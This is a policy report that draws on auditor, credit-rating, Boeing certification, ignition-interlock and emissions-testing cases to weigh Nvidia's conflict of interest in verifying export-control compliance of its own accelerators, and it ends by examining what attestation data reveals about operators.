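In February 2001, Andersen staff met to discuss Fastow's conflicts of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated Enron's fees could reach $100m a year and decided they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off the account after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt that December.

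The accounting professor Rick Antle told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that nobody yet had enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen, although this looks like a firm protecting its fees. He described the general problem this way: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client."

Enron is a difficult case for DeAngelo's argument that large audit firms have too much to lose from dishonesty. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3bn, so even $100m a year in fees from Enron would have been only about 1% of it. But the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm did, and they made most of the decisions. Andersen had also received a light penalty before, paying the SEC $7m in June 2001 over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43bn.

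In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm gave up its licences to audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the firm never recovered, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts. A penalty that large should deter almost anyone who expects it, but Andersen's staff apparently didn't. We can't tell from one failure how many other auditors the threat has kept honest.

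Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a second huge accounting scandal at WorldCom, another Andersen client. The act made four main changes to auditors' independence:

- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Listed companies fund most of it through a compulsory levy, so they can't withhold money from an inspector they dislike.
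- It bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still sell tax services.
- It requires a committee of directors who are independent of management to hire, pay and oversee the auditor.
- It requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years, although the company can keep the same firm.

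Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that the independence rules did more to make auditors look independent than to make them independent. That seems a little harsh, since inspectors who can punish an audit firm change its incentives. But the audited company still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

In 2025 the PCAOB reported serious gaps in 39% of the audits it had inspected the year before, down from 46%. The rate at the four largest firms was 20%. A gap means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, which doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also deliberately pick risky audits, so these rates don't represent audits in general.

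Oversight can also weaken as memories of a scandal fade. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had predicted something like this. In their account, an industry wins favourable rules, goes too far, suffers a backlash and regains its influence once the outrage has passed. An export-control regime set up after a smuggling scandal could weaken in the same way.

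### Do consulting fees buy leniency?

The SEC had tried to ban much of this consulting in 2000, before Enron collapsed. After the large accounting firms lobbied hard and members of Congress pressured the SEC, the SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. Researchers could then test whether companies that bought more consulting got easier audits.

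In the best-known test, *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used about 3,000 of the first disclosures, which companies filed between February and June 2001. To detect lenient auditing, they looked for two signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One was profit that just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts, and the other was large discretionary accruals. Profits depend partly on estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills, and discretionary accruals are the part of those estimates that a statistical model can't explain from the company's ordinary business.

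Companies that paid their auditors more for consulting showed more of both signs, and companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less. In the working-paper version, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002) found no link between consulting and other profit targets. They interpreted the results as evidence that consulting strengthens the auditor's economic bond with the client. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that shares of companies disclosing unexpectedly high consulting fees did slightly worse than their peers' on the day of disclosure, which the researchers called "modest evidence" that investors worried about audit quality.

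DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached a different conclusion the same year. They examined which of over 1,100 companies in financial distress received a going-concern warning, an auditor's statement that the company may not survive another year. Clients hate these warnings, so an auditor protecting its fees should have issued fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between consulting fees and the warnings.

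Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at restatements, where a company admits that its published accounts were wrong. The study used fee data for 1995 to 2000, broken down by type of service, to compare companies that had restated with similar companies that hadn't. Buying financial computer systems or internal auditing from the auditor made no significant difference to restatements, although Congress had banned both practices shortly before the paper appeared. Companies that bought more tax services restated less often. Only unspecified services had some link with more restatements.

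Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. An estimate that 2% rather than 3% of a company's customers won't pay is a small judgement, and either figure is hard to prove wrong. A going-concern warning is one of the most visible decisions an auditor makes, and if the auditor leaves it out and the client collapses, investors will sue. An auditor could accept a client's estimate of unpaid bills but still insist on a going-concern warning, so Frankel and colleagues and DeFond and colleagues may both be right. Restatements have a different weakness as evidence, because they include only the errors that somebody later caught.

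Companies also choose how much consulting to buy. A software company that doubles its sales in a year may need a new accounting system, and it will probably have large accruals too, because many of its recent bills to customers are still unpaid. It would look like a company with a lenient auditor even if the audit was perfect. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew redid the analysis in 2003, adjusting for financial performance, much of the link between consulting and accruals disappeared. Consulting can also improve an audit by teaching the auditor about the business, which might explain the result for tax services.

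A bigger limitation is that every auditor in these studies was paid by the company it audited. The studies could compare auditors who earned a lot from a client with auditors who earned less, but not with auditors who earned nothing from it. If the audit fee alone made every auditor a little too lenient, the studies would not have detected it.

Chip sales are more like the consulting fee than the audit fee, because both are separate business that the checker could lose by offending the client. The fee studies therefore don't justify assuming that Nvidia's sales corrupt its verdicts. But they don't rule it out either, because Enron paid its auditor about as much for consulting as for the audit, while Nvidia's sales are vastly larger than anything it could charge for a compliance check. The studies do suggest that a chipmaker is more likely to accept a slow reply from a server as network trouble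 than to hide a confirmed smuggling case.

### Bias that the checker doesn't notice

The economic studies mostly treat leniency as a choice, but an auditor can also be biased without knowing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this moral seduction. Pressure from a client builds gradually, and professionals adjust their judgement a little at a time while believing they are still objective. For example, an auditor who accepted an optimistic estimate last year has a reason to see this year's slightly more optimistic one as normal.

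*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested part of this theory. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. They read five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle and decided whether the company's treatment of each one was acceptable. The half who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of the treatments, while the half who imagined that an outside investor had hired them approved 21%.

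That difference is only just statistically significant, but the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently moved from Andersen after its conviction, and the consent form they signed mentioned auditor independence and bias. The client was fictional and the auditors weren't paid more for approving, so just imagining who had hired them seems to have been enough to produce the difference.

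The second experiment used 112 members of the public, mostly young adults, in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a company, one played the seller, and each had an agent to advise them. After giving their advice, the agents privately reported what they really thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their figure was close to an expert panel's estimate of $14m, so they had a financial reason to be honest. The sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6m and the buyers' agents $9.8m.

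The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9m, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1m. These estimates add up to only about an eighth of the gap between the two sides' figures.

The researchers also varied whether agents were paid a fixed fee, a share of the outcome, or through the hope of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents. The stakes were also only a few dollars. In the third experiment, every agent earned a fixed fee, and the bias appeared again whether or not the agents had met their clients.

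If bias is partly unconscious, heavy penalties will deter it less than the payoff model suggests, because people can't respond to the risk of being caught if they don't think they are doing anything wrong. Suppose an Nvidia engineer has spent a year helping an operator set up its data centre, and must then decide why 40 of its chips have stopped responding. The engineer may sincerely believe that the cause is a faulty switch, whatever the penalty for covering up diversion.

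The strength of this effect at a chipmaker is harder to estimate. The agents in the second and third experiments had just argued for one side, which a compliance officer shouldn't do. A chipmaker could keep its compliance staff away from customers, though the staff would still work for the company that made the sale. Unconscious bias also can't change whether two firmware measurements match, because software compares them.

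### The Gujarat experiment

The most convincing evidence comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat to change how factories get their auditors. They knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Three former SEC chairmen had recommended that American companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress hadn't required it.

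Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to both the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, they couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar those who filed false reports.

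Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

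1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever it reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeats are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050, so average pay stayed at $900.

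Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old rules, which let them compare audit reports with actual conditions in both groups.

#### What the auditors had been reporting

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59% of the factories over the limit. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted amount, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. If the factories had kept just within the limit, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster, so the auditors most likely invented readings that would pass without attracting attention.

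Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They reported truthfully more often at factories under the new rules than at factories that had hired them directly. This is strong evidence that the rules changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

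#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

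The number of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where factories expected the regulator to act on them. In export control, more accurate verdicts would deter few smugglers if BIS rarely acted on them.

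#### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package and didn't have enough factories to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but factories still choose them, an auditor benefits from being known as lenient. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or take a bribe from the factory.

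The accuracy bonus may have made auditors more accurate, because those under the new rules suddenly reported higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped on their own. When the researchers began back-checking factories under the old rules, auditors who had recently had one of those factories back-checked became more accurate at the others. Higher pay alone probably wasn't the cause, because audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money everywhere but told the truth more often only where the new rules applied.

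Two years may also be too short to find the reform's weaknesses. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### When the payer changes

Credit ratings offer a natural experiment on a narrower question. A rating agency such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but today the companies that issue the bonds mostly do. S&P's rival Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P switched in 1974, so in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

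Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. While investors paid, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. Safer bonds are unlikely to explain the rise, because a safer bond should have received a better rating from both agencies.

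S&P became more generous only where it had more reason to, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. This resembles the payoff model's prediction that a chipmaker will be most lenient with its largest customers. But the comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid.

Rating agencies that investors pay may not be neutral either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research which found that these agencies' ratings were biased towards what their investor clients wanted. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated shareholders. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, wants it to be rated highly. Similarly, if BIS paid for compliance checks, the checker might learn that finding violations pleased BIS.

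### How far the comparison holds

The table compares Nvidia, when it checks a non-US neocloud, with an American company's auditor and with an environmental auditor under Gujarat's old rules. The last column shows whether each feature makes Nvidia's conflict weaker or stronger than the American auditor's.

| Feature | Auditor of a US company | Gujarat auditor, old rules | Nvidia checking a neocloud | Nvidia's conflict |
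|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The client's independent directors | The factory | Nvidia, by requiring its own tool | Weaker |
| Who pays the checker | The client, through a fee | The factory, through a fee | The operator, by buying chips | Stronger |
| Can the client switch? | Yes, at some cost | Yes, easily | Only by using other chips, or a verifier that still relies on Nvidia's values | Weaker |
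| Judgement involved | A lot | Little, if the auditor takes real measurements | Little for firmware, a lot for location and missing reports | Weaker for firmware, similar for diversion |
| Self-review | The law bars most of it | None | Nvidia judges its own chips and firmware | Stronger |
| Liability for a false pass | Investors can sue, and regulators can fine or bar the auditor | The regulator can bar the auditor | Export penalties, which depend largely on what Nvidia knew | Probably stronger |
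| Oversight of the checker | PCAOB inspections, every year for the largest firms | Very little | No regular outside inspection | Stronger |

An advantage of having a chipmaker judge compliance is that operators can't shop around for a more lenient checker. In Gujarat, a factory that disliked an honest auditor could hire a more lenient one the next year, so lenient firms won business from strict ones. An operator with Nvidia chips can't do this, because even Intel's verifier depends on Nvidia's certificates and reference values. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to compete with other checkers on leniency. The operator could threaten to buy a rival's chips, but it would have to rewrite software and find another supplier, which is difficult in a shortage.

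The mechanical part of the check also protects against bias, but only because outsiders can repeat it. Measuring the particles in boiler smoke takes little judgement too, yet auditors in Gujarat made up results because they could write down any number they liked. Nvidia can't make up the results in a report that the GPU has signed. But when a chip stops reporting, the explanation is unsigned, and Nvidia has to decide whether to believe it, much as an auditor does with a client's estimate.

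Nvidia's conflict of interest is worse than an ordinary auditor's because it judges firmware that it wrote itself. An American auditor can't audit books that it kept for the client.

The biggest difference between these auditors and a chipmaker is the amount of money involved. In 2000 Enron provided about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer, which may be a server builder, provided 14% of its revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to the Libnanews figures. Paying auditors from a central fund could work in Gujarat because the fee was an auditor's main financial interest in a factory. If a government paid Nvidia for each check from such a fund, Nvidia would still want to sell the operator its next order of chips.

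## What happens when makers or sellers certify compliance in other industries?

An auditor sells its clients only services, while a chipmaker also makes the product it checks and hopes to sell more of it. Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft, suppliers of in-car breathalysers report on the drivers who pay them, and private garages test the exhaust of their own customers' cars. Each of these cases shares only part of Nvidia's conflict of interest, so it is evidence about that part and a poor guide to the rest.

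### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has to approve the design of a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of this work. About 1,500 Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, legally act for the FAA while Boeing pays and supervises them.

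The case for delegation is that the manufacturer has the expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA has delegated work in some form for decades, and from February 2009 to April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a major US airline. That record has many causes, but it makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails.

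In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on readings from a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The fullest inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the committee's Democratic staff. It reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 42 to 45 people, about 24 of them engineers, so each engineer had more than sixty representatives to watch.

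The FAA used to appoint Boeing's compliance representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appoints them, and they communicate with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. This saved the FAA time but weakened the representatives' tie to the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

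In 2016, while Boeing was certifying the MAX, it surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found four cases in which representatives kept quiet or approved a misleading description:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
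- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments and decided there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody passed the concern to the FAA.
- From 2015 to 2018 several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. They didn't tell the FAA.
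- In 2017 a representative knew that a sensor warning didn't work on most of the MAX fleet and didn't tell the FAA. Boeing went on delivering the aircraft.

Boeing disputes the first case. Its lawyer told the committee that staff had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record contained an instruction to use a different description outside the company.

The simulator result is the most instructive case for a chipmaker because no specific rule required the representatives to report it. They could withhold it and still believe they had done their job. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. Similarly, a chipmaker required to report only confirmed violations could withhold worrying location data without breaking its agreement.

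#### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions match weaknesses that the inquiries had found.

| Weakness | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose its representatives with little FAA involvement | From 2022, the FAA has to approve each new representative |
| Managers stood between representatives and FAA engineers | Representatives can speak to the FAA directly, and the FAA assigns advisers to them |
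| Representatives felt pressure from the company | Managers who interfere with them expose the company to civil penalties |
| Nobody had to report results like the simulator test | Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command |
| The FAA handed MCAS documents to Boeing without understanding the system | The FAA has to check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical features |

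The law left the representatives on Boeing's payroll. To reduce the harm from this conflict of interest, it made them answer to a second party and gave the FAA a right to information.

Penalties had been small until then. Boeing paid $1.21m to settle two cases, both involving alleged pressure on representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That was about eleven minutes of its 2020 revenue. The new law allows larger penalties, but the FAA first has to investigate. In February 2021, the Transportation Department's (DOT) Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing's structure still didn't ensure that representatives were independent enough. DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed the agency's handling of pressure complaints. FAA managers had asked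 to expand Boeing's delegated functions without knowing that investigations into such complaints were open.

#### Alternating weeks

The FAA had also taken back some of the work, barring Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this power in August 2023, and the inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. The attempt ended when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

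The second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates on alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. The FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power to issue all certificates for both aircraft.

This trial was a better test than regulators usually run, because Boeing and the FAA judged aircraft from the same factories against the same standard. But Boeing knew which weeks it was judging and that the FAA would compare the results. The trial is good evidence that Boeing's staff can do the job, but weaker evidence of how they will behave once the comparison stops. The FAA released no figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the trial would have detected.

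Issuing the certificates was also the more mechanical part of the work delegated to Boeing. It meant checking that a finished aircraft matched its approved design, which is a bit like checking that a chip's firmware matches a published value. The failures with MCAS came earlier, when representatives had to decide what counted as a new system and which test results mattered.

Boeing, like Nvidia, judges its own product and knows far more about it than the regulator does. But airlines have some reason to want strict checks, because they don't want unsafe aircraft, whereas an operator that has diverted its chips wants Nvidia to be lenient. Bad certification can also cause a crash that everybody sees, while a missed diversion may never be discovered.

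### Suppliers who report on the drivers who pay them

Ignition interlocks are the closest case here to a seller reporting on its own customers. An interlock is a breathalyser that stops a car from starting if it detects alcohol. All fifty US states use them for people convicted of drink-driving. The driver normally pays a private supplier for the interlock, and the supplier tells the authorities when the driver fails a test or tampers with the device.

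In Washington State, drivers lease an ignition interlock device from one of five manufacturers. This costs about $2,700 a year, including $1,800 for the lease, according to *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (Freeman, Cavin and colleagues, 2026), an audit for the state legislature. Drivers must visit a service centre at least every 65 days to have the device calibrated, and the police receive any recorded failures at each visit. Once a driver has met all the conditions, the manufacturer certifies this to the licensing department, and both the restriction and the lease end.

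#### Incentives in both directions

A supplier could attract drivers by overlooking their failures, but it can also profit from strictness. A Washington driver who fails a test in the last 180 days has to start those 180 days again, which can bring the supplier up to $900 in extra lease payments. In Oklahoma, a violation brings additional fees for both the service centre and the state, according to the State of Oklahoma's *Program and Device Violations*. The state therefore has a financial reason not to complain if suppliers report too many violations.

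Each driver brings a supplier little revenue, though. About 1,900 Washington drivers receive financial help with their devices each month, 11% of the total, so roughly 17,000 have one. If the five manufacturers share them equally, each earns about $6m a year from leases. Hiding one driver's violations protects at most $1,800 of that a year but risks the whole $6m, because the state could withdraw the supplier's certification. Under the payoff model, cheating for one driver would make sense only if the chance of exposure were below about 0.03%. Nvidia depends far more on its largest customers than these suppliers do on any one driver.

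That calculation assumes that the state would act, and it covers only a favour to one driver. A supplier that was slightly lenient with everybody could gain far more.

#### What the reporting rules ask for

States differ in how much discretion they leave to suppliers. Arizona requires manufacturers to report violations electronically in real time, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Ignition Interlock Program Guidelines for Manufacturers* (2018). In Mississippi, a supplier's declaration can certify that a driver has had no listed incidents in the past thirty days, according to a copy of the statute on Pocket Law. Tennessee's rules on sanctions for suppliers cover false information and helping a driver get around the device.

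Suppliers also need to know what counts as a violation. NHTSA's *Interlock Data Utilization*, a report from the US road-safety agency, found that states, courts and interlock companies define violations differently. A supplier has little room to do drivers favours if its system automatically reports any attempt to start the car with an alcohol reading of 0.04 or more. It has much more room if it can attribute a failed test to mouthwash.

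#### What auditors found

There is little evidence on whether suppliers hide violations. The Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles came closest to testing this in *Ignition Interlock Device Program* (2019), which reviewed the reports due from the state's five suppliers for January to July 2018. Every supplier had failed to submit at least one of four required reports. The department hadn't noticed because nobody was monitoring the contracts.

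A missing report doesn't prove that a supplier was protecting anyone. The department was slow to act even on the information it received. It failed to act within five working days on 18 of 60 requests from suppliers in one week to cancel a driver's licence, and it cancelled most of those licences only after the auditors asked.

Washington requires suppliers to report installations, removals and completion certificates within 48 hours, but Freeman and colleagues found that the licensing department didn't enforce the deadline. The department checked a monthly sample of records for billing errors but never verified the rest of the data, including whether the certificates were true. In their final report in April 2026, Freeman and colleagues recommended that the department fully enforce its contracts, and the department agreed.

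Officials with no commercial stake have also done poorly at reporting. Local monitors in six New York counties reported late or not at all in 55 of 70 incidents between 2010 and 2015, according to The Post-Journal's *State audit highlights lack of interlock device reporting* (2016). Washington Examiner's *Md. parole officers fail to report drunken drivers’ probation violations* reports that Maryland parole officers never told the courts about a driver who had violated probation 14 times in six months. Without a comparison of reporting by parties with and without a conflict of interest, nobody can say how much of the suppliers' poor reporting comes from their conflict and how much from ordinary neglect.

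A better study than the Florida and Washington audits would download the logs from a random sample of devices and compare them with what the suppliers had reported. Official claims about how well interlocks work can also depend on suppliers' data. AAMVA's *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices*, guidance from an association of motor-vehicle officials, says that the devices prevented 350,000 attempts at drink-driving in 2016, based on data from 11 suppliers. BIS would be relying on a supplier in much the same way if it judged Fleet Intelligence by Nvidia's own count of the diversions the product had deterred.

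Like Nvidia, ignition interlock suppliers sell a device, collect data from it and report on the buyer. But courts and licensing agencies send them customers, and no single customer is big enough to threaten them. If even these suppliers can miss required reports for months before anyone notices, a regulator shouldn't assume that a chipmaker's reports are complete just because the equipment sends data automatically.

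### Garages that compete to test cars

Many US states require regular exhaust tests and license private garages to do them. The garage earns a fee and may hope for repair work later. The driver wants a pass and can usually find another garage nearby.

In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), Thomas Hubbard used inspection records to model whether California drivers' choice of garage for this test depended on their car's previous result. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. If 40 in 100 drivers came back after a failure, for example, 52 would come back after a pass. Garages with high failure rates also attracted less business, so their reputation for strictness seems to have spread beyond the drivers they had failed.

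Hubbard's result shows that drivers reward leniency, but it doesn't by itself show that garages are lenient, since an honest garage also loses the customers it fails. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examines how garages behave, using 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State to compare pass rates at garages with more and fewer competitors nearby.

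Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car, which fits with drivers switching to those competitors. New garages appear to have used leniency to win their first customers. The state limits what a garage can charge for the test, so garages can't compete freely on price and have more reason to compete by passing cars.

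The researchers couldn't assign competitors to garages at random, so some of the link could reflect differences between neighbourhoods. For instance, car owners in a busy district might maintain their vehicles better. But Hubbard's finding about drivers makes competition a more convincing explanation. In an earlier study, Pierce and Snyder also found that inspectors who worked at several garages adjusted their pass rates towards the norm at each one, much as the Gujarat auditors became stricter or more lenient under different rules.

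A chipmaker that is the only possible verifier of its chips does not face this pressure, because operators cannot switch to a more lenient verifier. This monopoly protects the regulator, but it does not reduce Nvidia's larger interest in selling chips.

The protection could disappear if a government tried to fix Nvidia's conflict of interest by licensing several private verifiers and letting operators choose between them. The verifiers would be independent of Nvidia, but like garages, they would have a reason to be lenient because customers could go elsewhere. Competition between chipmakers could have a similar effect if each judged its own customers. Operators might then favor the chipmaker that was more lenient about chips that stopped reporting, unless the government set the same rules for all chipmakers.

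### The European rule on tachograph workshops

Lawmakers can also treat the commercial tie itself as the problem. Lorries in the European Union carry a tachograph, which records driving time so that inspectors can check whether drivers take their breaks. Transport companies pay approved workshops to install, calibrate and seal the device. If a transport company owned the workshop, its own staff could calibrate the device used to check its drivers.

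Article 24 of EU Regulation 165/2014 requires member states to take measures to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies. They must take additional specific measures where the risk is serious. They must also audit workshops' procedures at least every two years and make unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. If a country picks that 10% at random, a workshop has about a 59% chance of going five years without an unannounced audit.

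The regulation allows a member state to inspect such workshops more closely instead of forbidding common ownership. The transport company also still chooses and pays the workshop, so the pressure that Hubbard found among drivers could remain. But the law at least addresses who has an interest in the result, which the standard architecture for remote attestation doesn't. A similar rule for accelerators would presume that a company shouldn't verify operators it sells chips to or owns shares in, and Nvidia would be the clearest case of a serious risk.

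### When delegation has worked

Boeing's return to issuing airworthiness certificates is the best evidence here that an interested party can certify compliance acceptably, though several things helped. Boeing had to apply a standard that the FAA had already approved. FAA inspectors did the same job in alternate weeks, so the agency could compare Boeing's results with its own. Boeing had also lost this authority for years, which made the threat of losing it again credible.

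Much the same conditions could hold when Nvidia compares firmware measurements, if someone else can repeat the comparison and approve the values. They are much harder to meet when Nvidia decides why a chip has stopped reporting. There is no approved design to check the explanation against, and a second checker would need access to the operator's site or records as well as the chip's signed report.

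The interlock audits suggest that the regulator's attention may matter as much as the reporter's motives. Florida's suppliers could miss reports because nobody kept a list of what was due. To notice that Nvidia had left out some chips, BIS would need a list of the chips that should report, and the Megaspeed case shows that even Nvidia didn't have a complete one.

The FAA could take over issuing certificates from Boeing because it had inspectors who could do the work. BIS doesn't run a verifier, so if it lost confidence in Nvidia's checks, it could stop relying on them but couldn't take them over.

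## What could the chipmaker learn from verification traffic?

When Nvidia checks an accelerator, it also learns something about the company that runs it. Verification traffic consists of the requests, identifiers and telemetry that reach a verifier during checks. Over several months, it can show how many chips an operator has switched on, where they are and how heavily they are used. A supplier could use this information in a price negotiation, or to spot customers who are moving to a rival, even if all its compliance verdicts were accurate.

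There is no established case of Nvidia misusing attestation data. The concern rests on what the data can reveal and on how other companies have behaved when they had access to their customers' or competitors' business information.

### What reaches Nvidia

Nvidia learns from a bare attestation which chip is being checked and which network address the request came from. Its privacy notice for NRAS, the service that appraises the evidence, lists IP addresses, each GPU's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. Nvidia's other two attestation services handle parts of the same check. According to Nvidia's documentation, a request for a certificate's status contains that certificate's identifier, so requests to the revocation service also identify the chip. A request for reference values reveals less. The example request on the IETF wiki names a product and a firmware version but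 no individual device. Nvidia still applies the same privacy notice to the reference-value service, including the part about device identities.

In September 2026 Nvidia revised its terms for confidential computing, which now also mention "service metadata" and telemetry from the attestation software. Commercial users need a paid licence and must keep usage records that Nvidia can audit. The licence and records make it much easier to tell which company is behind an IP address, which can otherwise be hard.

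Fleet Intelligence collects far more data, and does so under the operator's name. According to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, a company opens an Nvidia account, fills in a survey and waits for Nvidia to approve its application. The agent on each server then sends machine metadata, which describes the server and rarely changes, and telemetry, which is a continuing series of measurements. Nvidia lists every field in both.

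| Subject | Bare attestation | What Fleet Intelligence adds | What Nvidia could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chip's certificate and unique identity | Serial numbers of GPUs and disks, and an identifier for each server | Which purchased chips are in use, and which ones share a server |
| Network | The IP address that sent the request | The server's name and its public and private addresses | Which chips are at the same site |
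| Software | Firmware and driver versions | Versions of the operating system and of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform | How quickly the operator installs updates |
| Other suppliers | Nothing | The processor's maker and model, the disk vendor and the network card's hardware address | Who else sells to the operator |
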